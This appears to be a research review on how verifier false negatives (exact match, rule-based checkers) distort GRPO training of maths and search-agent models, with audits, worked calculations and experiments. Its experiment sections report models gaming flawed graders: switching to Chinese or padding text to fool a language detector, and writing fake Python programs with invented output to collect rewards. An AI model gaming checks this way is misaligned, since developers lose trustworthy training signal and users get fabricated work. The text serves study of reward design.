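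The largest audit concerns mathematics, where training on automatically checked answers is most common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that recognises some equivalent formulas as well as identical strings. The checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two model judges reread those answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one error. Because both judges had to agree, the count is more likely too low than too high.

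The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, must be much lower. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make a million answers. If the checker accepted nearly all of the other 774,000, it rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct answers, or roughly 10%. The rate would be higher if many of those others lacked the required format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a similar rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on another set of maths problems.

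Xu and colleagues name "language differences" as the leading cause, followed by formatting and notation. The label suggests answers in Chinese or German, but the appendix defines it as ordinary words, labels and phrasing around the mathematics. It has four subtypes:

- Explanatory text that only one of the two answers contains.
- Variable names, as when the reference is "16,3,1,1" and the model writes "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1".
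- Phrasing and conciseness, as with "odd" for "Any odd number of participants".
- Separators and similar details, as with "1 and 3" for "1,3".

None of these involves translation, so the audit gives no rate for correct answers in the wrong language. The breakdown by cause is also less reliable than the total, because one of the two judges assigned the causes automatically and labelled problems, not individual answers. Some examples in the taxonomy are debatable too. It treats "1.3%" as correct where the reference is "1.27%", though many teachers would not accept that answer.

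#### Testing the checker without a model

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them invented for the test, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites must be wrong, so the test needed no human or model judges.

Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. The second-highest configuration, at 87.3%, never rejected a correct answer. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, and a training run that treats a crash as a failure would give those answers zero. Without the invented references, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two configurations swap places.

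With Math-Verify's default settings, changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These changes made up about half of the test, so the overall failure rates depend on which rewrites Xin chose to include. The checker rejected 37% of the whitespace and punctuation changes and only about 3% of all the others. A model that ends its answers with a full stop could therefore lose many rewards that it would have received without the full stop.

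Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested plain string comparison on real answers from a small Qwen2.5 model. It agreed with human annotators on only 75.9% of the 5,556 answers they marked, but the sample distorted that rate because Xin had drawn it to cover unusual answer forms and cases where checkers disagreed. On all 199,984 answers, plain comparison accepted 24.7% and the most flexible of four rule-based checkers accepted 26.3%, so plain comparison rejected only about 6% of the answers that the more flexible checker would have accepted. The human marks also call for some caution, because two annotators agreed on all 200 answers they both marked, which Xin calls atypical for a task with ambiguous cases.

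These rates don't carry over to search agents. A maths answer is usually a number or a formula, and a program can test whether two formulas are equal. It can't compute that the Palace of Placentia is Greenwich Palace. Some maths failures also can't occur under EM, because the SQuAD clean-up deletes a final full stop before comparing answers. Wording seems to matter more outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct maths answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

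### Other languages

A search found no similar audit of multilingual question answering. The closest figure comes from *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026), which uses questions and answers to label who did what in a sentence. The researchers inspected 50 Hebrew cases that their metric had rejected and judged 25 of them acceptable. This is again the share of rejections that were mistaken, and it is not a rate for EM or F1 because the metric compares meanings using a similarity threshold.

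A single multilingual rate at which EM rejects correct answers might not be very useful. If the reference is "Germany", EM rejects "Deutschland" every time, so the rate would mostly depend on how often a model answers in a language other than the reference's. That varies with the model, the prompt and the language of the retrieved pages. The English audits can't provide such a rate, because their breakdowns have no category for a correct answer in another language.

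### Search agents, with and without training

For search agents, most of the evidence comes from papers that report EM alongside a more lenient score. On HotpotQA, *MAGE* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, scored 89.5% with a model judge and 42.5% with EM. A simpler method, which showed the model eight worked examples, scored 78.5% and 55.5%, so switching from the judge to EM reverses the ranking. The likely reason is that a model gives terser answers after seeing examples, which also separated the two InstructGPT rows.

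The measured size of such gaps depends on the judge's accuracy, and judges tend to be lenient. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crowded images, graded 1,800 answers with EM, then used a model judge for those that didn't match. Human reviewers overturned 64 of the verdicts, 61 for accepting a wrong answer and only 3 for rejecting a correct one. An audit that relies on a judge like this will count some of EM's correct rejections as mistakes. But the 61 errors were only 7% of the accepted answers, far too few to explain a gap of 47 points.

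*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found little difference between string matching and model judges. Two judges relabeled 1,770 outcomes that a strict string comparison had already sorted into three classes: correct, naming a particular candidate answer, or anything else. They agreed with the string comparison on 96.6% and 95.9% of the outcomes. Most of the disagreements were over answers that the string program couldn't parse, for example because the model had put the answer line in bold. The bold answers would have received no reward in training. Among the 1,515 outcomes the program could parse, agreement was 98.2%. So string matching can work very well on search agents when their answers follow a set format.

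*A²Search* (2025), which trains agents to give several answers to ambiguous questions, also rescored its results with a judge and found conclusions "highly consistent" with those from EM. This supports using EM to compare the agents in that study, but it doesn't show that few correct answers scored zero.

The most useful comparison is in *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *s3* scored agents on six question-answering datasets with EM and with a looser metric, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference or if a model judge approves it. One of the agents was the 7-billion-parameter model from *Search-R1*, trained with EM. The team also had three models without that training write answers from the documents this agent had retrieved.

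| Model that wrote the answer | Looser metric | EM | Share of accepted answers that EM rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B, trained with EM | 52.7% | 43.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 54.0% | 17.3% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 56.4% | 24.4% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, untrained | 57.8% | 9.8% | 83% |

All four models worked from the same searches, and their scores on the looser metric are within about five points of each other. Under EM, the trained agent scores at least 19 points higher than any of the others. Most of that advantage comes from wording, because the agent had trained on about 170,000 questions with EM as the reward and had learned to write short answers in the style of the dataset. Differences in the prompts may also account for part of the gap.

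Jiang and colleagues also report that their looser metric agreed with human judgement on 96.4% of samples, and EM on only 15.8%. The 15.8% figure can't apply to agents trained with EM, such as Search-R1's, because the two metrics differ on just 9% of that agent's answers. If the looser metric nearly always agrees with human judgement, EM must also do so most of the time.

An audit of a fixed sample describes one model at one moment. Audits of untrained models probably overstate how often EM will reject correct answers later in training, though they may describe the first steps quite well. The rate could also rise during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They hypothesize a similar drift for checkers that have reference answers.

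A low rate after training is also hard to interpret. The agent may have learned to write "Germany" where it used to write "Federal Republic of Germany", which does the user no harm. Or it may have stopped giving some kinds of correct answer, such as a valid item that the dataset's list leaves out. The audit couldn't count those answers because they would no longer appear in the sample.

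## What a wrongly given zero does to the policy update: the calculation

GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so wrongly rejecting one answer changes the update for all of them. If the model sometimes writes the answer the way it appears in the reference, it learns to do so more often. If it never does, it learns nothing from EM about that question, however often it finds the right answer.

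### One group of five answers

Suppose a model answers the World Cup question five times, and the only reference answer is "Germany". Three of its answers are correct, but only one matches the reference. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from EM, from token F1, and from a reward that accepted every correct answer.

| Answer | Correct? | EM | Advantage from EM | Token F1 | Advantage from F1 | Advantage if all correct answers earned 1 |
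|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | yes | 1 | +2.00 | 1 | +1.51 | +0.82 |
| Federal Republic of Germany | yes | 0 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.03 | +0.82 |
| Deutschland | yes | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.07 | +0.82 |
| West Germany | no | 0 | −0.50 | 0.67 | +0.65 | −1.22 |
| Argentina | no | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.07 | −1.22 |

The EM rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the accepted answer gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and the others get (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. With correct rewards, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49. (Some code divides by four instead of five when computing the standard deviation. The EM advantages are then 1.79 and −0.45, with the same signs.)

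EM gives "Deutschland" the same negative advantage as "Argentina", although a correct reward would give it a positive one. That advantage also applies to everything else the model wrote in the rollout, including its search queries.

Wrongly given zeros harm good search queries less than they harm the wording of correct answers. If all three correct rollouts used the same query, their pushes on it add up to roughly 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, compared with +2.45 under correct rewards. The update still reinforces the query, but less than half as strongly. The word "Deutschland" appears only in a rollout with a negative advantage, so nothing offsets the push against it.

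F1 is worse in this group because it gives "West Germany" a positive advantage and both rejected correct answers a negative one, so the update makes a wrong answer more likely. Cover match would accept "Federal Republic of Germany", but it would also accept "West Germany" and give both an advantage of +0.82.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer with partial credit can also get the same advantage as one with full credit. Suppose the gold answer is "Germany" and a group contains one wrong answer, "West Germany", and four correct answers, all "Deutschland". F1 gives the wrong answer 0.67 and the correct ones zero, so the advantages are +2 for the wrong answer and −0.5 for each correct one, just as they would be if the wrong answer had scored 1. Correct rewards would give −2 and +0.5, so F1 reverses every sign. EM would do no harm here, because it would give all five answers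 zero and every advantage would be zero.

Groups like these may be rare when answers are short and tidy. Xin recomputed the advantages for 24,998 groups of eight maths answers, and switching from plain string comparison to the most flexible rule-based checker changed the sign of an advantage in only 0.83% of groups. Such groups are probably much more common among untrained search agents. In the *s3* comparison, EM gave zero to most of the untrained models' answers that the looser metric accepted.

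### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

A group teaches the model nothing about the question if all its rewards are equal. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the chance of this for rewards of 0 or 1:

$$D(q, G) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, and $G$ is the group size. The first term covers groups with only ones and the second covers groups with only zeros.

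Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. With a perfect verifier, a group of five is all zeros with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, the acceptance rate falls to 20% and the chance of an all-zero group rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the extra 25% of groups, the model answered correctly at least once, but every answer scored zero. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies to these groups, but it does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

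The effect reverses on easy questions.

| True success rate | Groups of five with equal rewards, perfect verifier | The same, if half of correct answers are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 77% |
| 40% | 9% | 33% |
| 80% | 33% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 6% |

When the model always answers correctly, a perfect verifier gives all its answers the same reward, so they produce no update. A string comparison that rejects half of those answers produces unequal rewards in 94% of groups, and the rewards differ only because of how the model worded its answers. String comparison therefore reduces the number of updates from questions the model finds hard and adds many updates that teach only phrasing on questions it has already mastered.

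Larger groups lose their training signal less often. At the same 20% acceptance rate, increasing the group from five attempts to eight lowers the chance of an all-zero group from 33% to 17%, but requires 60% more rollouts.

The formula applies to a single question, and using it with a success rate averaged over many questions underestimates how often a group's rewards are equal. Nie and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The average success rate was 32.5%, which predicts equal rewards in 56% of groups of two. The actual figure was 90%, because the model always failed 57.5% of the questions and always solved 22.5%. In one training run with groups of four, 69% of groups had equal rewards.

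Most of those lost groups would exist with a perfect verifier too. Comparing two verifiers on the same rollouts helps to isolate the part that false negatives cause:

- Xu and colleagues trained on hard maths problems with eight attempts each. Early in training, their rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while model judges found none for 35%.
- Xin's maths groups had equal rewards 67.0% of the time under plain string comparison and 64.8% under the more flexible checker.

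The 15-point gap is probably too high for maths in general, because choosing problems with low measured pass rates can also select problems whose correct answers a checker tends to reject. Xin's gap of about 2 points is probably too low, because it also counts groups in which every answer scores one. String matching makes those groups rarer, which offsets part of the increase in all-zero groups.

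F1 can provide a training signal in some groups where EM provides none. Jayadas and colleagues expected it to matter because a reward with more possible values makes ties less common. If the answers are "Federal Republic of Germany", "Deutschland" twice, "Argentina" and "Brazil", EM gives five zeros. F1 gives the first answer 0.4 and an advantage of +2, which is useful even though each "Deutschland" still gets an advantage of −0.5. The 0.1 floor from *ReSearch* doesn't help when all five answers are well formatted and share no word with the reference, because they all get 0.1.

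Nie and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to give every accepted answer a fixed advantage of +1 and every rejected one −1. A group in which every answer scores zero then produces an update again. This works well if the verifier is right, but if it rejects a whole group of correct answers because of their form, every answer in the group would get −1.

### How the model's wording drifts

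A simpler model shows what repeated updates do to the wording. Suppose that an attempt at a question has three possible outcomes:

- correct, in the reference form ("Germany"), with probability 0.1
- correct, in another form ("Deutschland"), with probability 0.4
- wrong, with probability 0.5

The model gives each outcome a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising one logit makes that outcome more likely at the expense of the others. A basic policy-gradient update changes each logit in proportion to

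$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of outcome $i$, $p_i$ its probability, $r_i$ its reward, and $\bar r$ the average reward. The average is 0.1 under EM and 0.5 under a reward for meaning.

| Outcome | Probability | Change under EM | Change under a reward for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reference form | 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
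| Correct, another form | 0.4 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

EM lowers the logit of "Deutschland", the model's most common correct answer, almost as much as that of all its wrong answers together (−0.04 versus −0.05). The reduction per attempt is the same, and the totals differ only because the model writes "Deutschland" slightly less often than it answers incorrectly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the sizes of these updates but not their signs. The calculation also applies to PPO, because it requires only a baseline close to the average reward.

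The model also learns to answer correctly more slowly under EM. In the first small step, the total probability of a correct answer grows nearly 12 times as fast under the reward for meaning as under EM, or seven times as fast after dividing by the standard deviation.

However, EM doesn't lower this model's final accuracy. "Germany" is the only outcome with an above-average reward, so its probability approaches 1 with enough updates. The model ends up always giving the correct answer in the reference's wording.

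A reward for meaning would probably narrow the wording too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with several equally rewarded correct answers and no penalty for drift, and found that the answer with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. In the example, that answer is "Deutschland". EM would also lead to a single wording, the one in the dataset.

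The three logits in this example are separate, but a real network uses the same parameters for every question. Making "Deutschland" less likely here may also make "Frankreich" less likely when the answer is France. Many small updates like this could add up to a general convention, such as answering with a short English name.

### False negatives that the model can and can't avoid

That calculation depends on the model sometimes writing the reference form, "Germany". If the probability of that form is 0, no attempt earns a reward, so the average reward and all three changes under EM are 0. Rad and colleagues make the more general point that reinforcement learning can amplify an answer the model already gives but can't create one it never gives.

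In practice the boundary is gradual. If the model writes the reference form once in 1,000 attempts, a group of five contains it about 0.5% of the time. A single success would get an advantage of +2, but the question might come up only once or twice in the whole run.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. If a verifier rejects correct answers in a particular format, the model can learn to avoid that format and then improve at the task, but it gets no useful signal in a subject area where the verifier rejects everything.

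Some reference answers in question-answering datasets are effectively impossible to match. A competent model won't write "eddieredmayne" for Eddie Redmayne, so its correct answers to that question score zero under EM. Training on such a question wastes computation but doesn't teach the model a bad habit.

Avoidable false negatives teach the model a habit, which can be more harmful than giving shorter answers. For example, if a translated dataset leaves the reference answer to a Thai question in English, a model that sometimes answers in English will learn to do so more often.

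When a false negative is unavoidable, F1 can do more harm than EM. If the model never writes "Germany" or a correct longer name such as "Federal Republic of Germany", its highest-scoring answer may be "West Germany". F1 would then train the model towards the wrong country, while EM would leave it unchanged.

### When errors only slow learning down

There is a well-known argument that verifier errors are less serious than this. Gupta and Joshi give a short version, which starts by assuming that the verifier errs at random. It rejects every correct answer with the same probability $\rho^-$, the false-negative rate, and accepts every wrong one with the same probability $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

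$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

For a correct answer this equals $1 - \rho^-$, and for a wrong one it equals $\rho^+$. If the model is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is $\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, cancels the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] - \bar r = J\,(r^* - p), \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

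A perfect verifier would give $r^* - p$, so random errors multiply the signal by $J$ and keep its direction as long as $J$ is positive. This factor, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that is no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, which El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The update shrinks to

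$$\alpha = J \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

of its proper size, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the rewards the verifier gives. With a success rate of 0.4 and half of the correct answers rejected, $J$ is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.49 and $\tilde\sigma$ is 0.40, so $\alpha$ is 0.61. The division makes up for part of the loss.

Rad and colleagues turned this into a prediction about a whole training run. In their simplest model, the probability $w$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

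$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction. If $J$ is above 0, wrong answers die out, and at 0.5 the paper estimates that this takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is below 0, wrong answers take over.

By this reasoning, EM looks fairly safe. It accepts few wrong answers, so $J$ is roughly the share of correct answers it accepts. Even for the InstructGPT model, where EM rejected 82% of correct answers, $J$ would be about 0.18, so learning would be slow but in the right direction.

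Even when errors are random, the prediction that they change only the speed of training needs some qualification. El Mansouri and colleagues show that when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction by injecting errors while training small Qwen2.5 models, and the accuracy gap persisted when the models got more rollouts per question. This is only a partial test of the theory, because more rollouts aren't the same as more training steps.

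### Why string-matching errors aren't random

The derivation starts by assuming that grading errors are random, which isn't true of string matching. Egashira and colleagues call errors random if all correct answers are equally likely to be misgraded, whatever the question and whatever the model wrote, and the same holds among wrong answers. They call errors systematic if the probability depends on the question or on what the model wrote. EM always gives the same answer to a question the same score. If the reference answer is "Germany", a false-negative rate of 80% means that the model currently writes, for example, "Deutschland" four times for each time it writes "Germany".

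In the three-outcome example, EM rejects 0.4 of the 0.5 probability on correct answers, a false-negative rate of 80%, so $J$ is 0.2. A verifier that rejected 80% of correct answers at random would have the same $J$ and the same average reward. It would change the logits by +0.01 for the reference form, +0.04 for the other correct form and −0.05 for wrong answers, a fifth of the changes under the reward for meaning. EM also changes the logit for wrong answers by −0.05, but it changes the logit for the other correct form by −0.04 instead of +0.04.

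$J$ correctly predicts the average effect. In the first group of five, EM accepts one of the three correct answers and neither of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 1/3 and $\alpha$ is 0.41. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is 0.83 under EM, which is 41% of the 2.04 gap under correct rewards. But the average for correct answers combines one advantage of +2 with two of −0.5, and each one affects the model separately.

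The false-negative rate also changes during training because the model's wording changes. In the example, as "Germany" replaces "Deutschland", the rate falls from 80% towards 0 and $J$ rises from 0.2 towards 1.

Errors can also cluster by question. Suppose again that the model is right 40% of the time and the verifier rejects half of all correct answers, but now because half of the questions have reference answers that no response could match. The model learns nothing from those questions and learns normally from the rest. The share of all-zero groups of five is 54%, compared with 33% when the same number of rejections falls at random.

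Xin found signs of clustering in real maths rollouts. Within groups of eight, verifier errors had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to 0 for answers with units and between about 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots and intervals. Some of the correlation may come from question difficulty, since a hard question has few correct answers to reject, and Xin doesn't claim to have separated out this effect.

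Gupta and Joshi found no theory like Rad and colleagues' for errors that depend on the response and that a model can exploit. Existing corrections for random errors don't handle these errors. El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from each reward and divide the result by $J$. With no false positives and a $J$ of 0.2, an accepted answer gets 5 and a rejected one gets 0, so "Deutschland" and "Argentina" still receive the same reward.

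## Experiments that add or remove false negatives during training

The calculation gives the direction of each update, but it treats every question separately and allows as many small steps as needed. In real training, all questions share one network and the run stops after a few hundred steps. To test what happens under these conditions, some researchers make a perfect checker reject some correct answers, while others start with an ordinary checker and accept the correct answers it rejects.

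### Breaking a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756" from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates exercises together with their answers. A program can grade these sums without mistakes, so the team knew which rewards were wrong and could track the models' true accuracy throughout training.

These experiments trained two base models (models without instruction training), Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each problem. The difficulty was set so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

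They then added both random errors, which the model can't avoid by changing what it writes, and systematic ones like EM's, which it may learn to avoid. The random errors affected 20% or 50% of correct answers. The main systematic rule rejected a correct answer if the response contained a backslash followed by a square bracket, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. This was the most common formatting pattern in runs with the perfect checker. A second rule rejected correct answers without the code. After training, the team gave each model 500 new problems and 16 attempts at each.

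| Correct answers that the checker rejected | Qwen3 1.7B, final accuracy | OLMo3 7B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20%, at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50%, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Those with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Those without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Rejecting the most popular format did almost no lasting harm. Both models first stopped using the formula code, then improved much as usual, but later. Egashira and colleagues call this a delay, meaning true accuracy stays below the clean run's for a while but ends up at a similar level. They describe the effect of moderate random errors the same way.

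The description fits Qwen in every row. It fits OLMo less well. OLMo finished 13.5 points below its clean run when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, and 8.9 points below when the checker required the formula code. Accuracy varied modestly across three random seeds in the team's main experiments, so a gap of half a point means little, but OLMo's gaps look too large to ignore.

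Random rejections hurt OLMo more than a rule against the format it used most, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that, late in training, the model solves every problem 90% of the time. All four attempts in a group are then correct about 66% of the time, and a perfect checker gives them equal rewards, so there is no update. A checker that rejects half of correct answers at random would give unequal rewards to most of these groups, so in about 57% of all groups the update would favour some correct answers over others purely by chance. These updates average out to zero, but they add noise that the model can't avoid, whereas a format rule stops causing errors as soon as the model abandons the format.

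The task also makes recovery fairly easy. Untrained Qwen scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used for training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. At the lower temperature, it solved 93.8% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with the perfect checker. Training mainly taught Qwen to do reliably what it could already do sometimes. False negatives might do more harm on a task where correct answers are rare before training.

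Egashira and colleagues found the same general patterns with two other training algorithms, with a small instruction-tuned model, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The gaps between the clean run and the runs with false negatives were wider for the large model. They attribute this to stopping its training after 250 steps instead of 500.

### The model that switched to Chinese

The problems were in English, but the most extreme rule rejected every correct answer whose response was also in English. An automatic language detector classified each response, so a model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and the detector reported another language.

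At the start, the checker rejected nearly all correct answers, but the model could still learn from the few it accepted. With 256 attempts per step and 20% accuracy, a model produces about 51 correct answers per step. If the checker accepted just one in 100 of them, the model would earn a reward about every second step, and that attempt would have a large positive advantage because the rest of its group had scored zero.

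The share of rejected correct answers fell quickly, and accuracy then rose. The delay was longer than with the format rule because the models first had to find a way to pass the language test. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words until the detector no longer classified them as English. The paper plots the training curves for these runs but doesn't give their final accuracy.

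This is direct evidence that a grading mistake can change the language a model writes in, even when nobody intended to reward a particular language. A developer who looked only at the accuracy curve would see a slow but successful run. They would have to read the responses to discover that Qwen now answered English questions in Chinese, or that OLMo's text was full of repetition.

EM with English reference answers would usually push the other way, from "Deutschland" to "Germany". EM scores only the final answer, so a model could still reason in German and earn the reward by writing "Germany" at the end. Qwen could switch languages without translating its answer, because the digits of a sum are the same in Chinese and English, but a search agent has to know the English name. That is easy for Germany and may be hard for a village or a minor official.

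### Why rewarding wrong answers did more damage

Token F1 and cover match also reward some wrong answers, and the experiments on sums gave much worse results for this kind of error. Egashira and colleagues tried a rule that accepted any answer within 10% of the correct value. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers, because the models had learned to get close and gained little reward from getting closer. Qwen finished at 69.2% and OLMo at 54.3%.

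F1 does something similar when it gives 0.67 to a date with the wrong year, but it still gives the right date a higher reward. In a group that contains both, the right date therefore gets the higher advantage. The rule for sums gave close answers the full reward, so the exact value never scored higher than a near miss.

A rule that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6% for Qwen and 2.0% for OLMo. The models wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. A rule that accepted any response with "Certainly" did less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.3% and 54.3%, because a response can open with "Certainly!" and still contain a proper calculation.

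To explain the difference, the team measured what it calls *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have had with correct rewards. A common trigger leads to collapse if this value is negative, meaning that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than others, and to a plateau if it is positive. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

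False negatives can't reward a wrong answer, which limits the damage they do. A model that abandons one format because of them can still earn rewards by getting the sum right in another. A false positive can remove that incentive, because a model that discovers "python" always earns a reward of 1 gains nothing from getting the sum right.

### Repairing an ordinary checker

Injected errors are easy to study but may not resemble real ones. Xu and colleagues studied the mistakes that Prime Verifier, the rule-based checker from their audit, makes on its own. They used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, on 5,000 hard problems. Prime Verifier set the rewards, and model judges separately graded the same attempts to find its mistakes.

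Early in training, the checker and the judges differed by 15 points on the share of problems with no accepted attempt. The gap narrowed later, as one would expect if the models were learning which forms of an answer the checker accepts. Even so, false negatives made up about 20% of attempts on average.

The paper also reports that the share of problems with at least one false negative rose to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other by the end of training, and suggests that the models were exploring more and more answer formats. But this share is cumulative, so it cannot fall. The models attempted each problem eight times in each of 12 passes through the data, and the share would rise even if the rate of false negatives stayed constant or fell.

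To test whether correcting these errors helps, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck answers that Prime Verifier rejects. If TinyV classifies an answer as correct, the attempt gets a reward. They then trained both 7-billion-parameter models with and without TinyV, on 5,000 problems chosen because they had produced false negatives.

| Test | Qwen2.5: Prime Verifier alone | Qwen2.5: with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math: Prime Verifier alone | Qwen2.5-Math: with TinyV |
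|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

The average for Qwen2.5 rose from 51.82% to 54.46%, but nearly all the gain came from HardVerify-Math. On the other three tests combined, the gain was 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math gained 1.6 points on those three, mostly from AMC, a set of competition problems. The AMC scores are all multiples of 1/83, so the set probably has 83 problems, and a rise of 4.8 points would mean four more correct answers.

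HardVerify-Math consists of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because the answers are difficult to check. A language model grades the responses, which is reasonable for such problems, but it may apply the same standard of correctness as TinyV, which was trained on labels from language models. If both wrongly accept the same answers, part of the measured improvement is not real.

The other three tests may instead understate any gain from training with TinyV, because Prime Verifier grades them. A model that learned from TinyV to write correct answers in a wider range of forms would lose marks for doing so. A fair comparison would have people grade both models' answers on all four tests without knowing which model wrote each one.

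The team also trained on 5,000 problems with simple numerical answers, which Prime Verifier can check easily. Qwen2.5-Math then averaged 56.9% on the three ordinary tests, the same as with TinyV, but scored only 55.8% on HardVerify-Math. So removing questions whose answers are hard to check can also avoid false negatives, but the model then seems to learn less about such questions.

Another reason for caution about Qwen2.5-Math is an experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, in which random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They also cite evidence that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Because its score can rise even with random rewards, it is a poor measure of the harm from wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues avoided this difficulty by generating new problems.

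### A theorem about slower learning

Xu and colleagues also present a theorem to show that false negatives slow learning. They compare a run with correct rewards and a run with false negatives, and measure how far each policy moves in one training step:

$$\delta_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\mathrm{GT}}_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{GT}}_{k}\right) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\mathrm{FN}}_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{FN}}_{k}\right)$$

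- $\pi^{\mathrm{GT}}_k$ is the policy after $k$ steps with correct rewards.
- $\pi^{\mathrm{FN}}_k$ is the policy after $k$ steps with false negatives.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The theorem states that $\delta_k$ is positive at every step, so the run with correct rewards always moves further. The paper calls this distance "learnability". The argument relies on three conditions about acceptance rates, where each run's rate is the share of answers that its own reward accepts:

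1. The rate with correct rewards rises at every step.
2. That rate never doubles in one step.
3. That rate is always higher than the rate in the run with false negatives.

The theorem's statement leaves out the second condition, but the proof depends on it. The condition is strange for hard problems, where a model's success rate might easily rise from 1% to 3%. It also conflicts with the paper's idealised update rule. With the weight of 0.001 that Xu and colleagues used for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, that rule would raise the success rate on a problem from 20% to almost 100% in a single step.

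The proof has a more serious gap. It gets from one run to the other by lowering the acceptance rates before and after the step by the same amount, which is valid only if both runs improve by the same number of percentage points in that step. It also uses the same starting acceptance rate for both runs, although a checker with false negatives accepts fewer of the starting model's answers.

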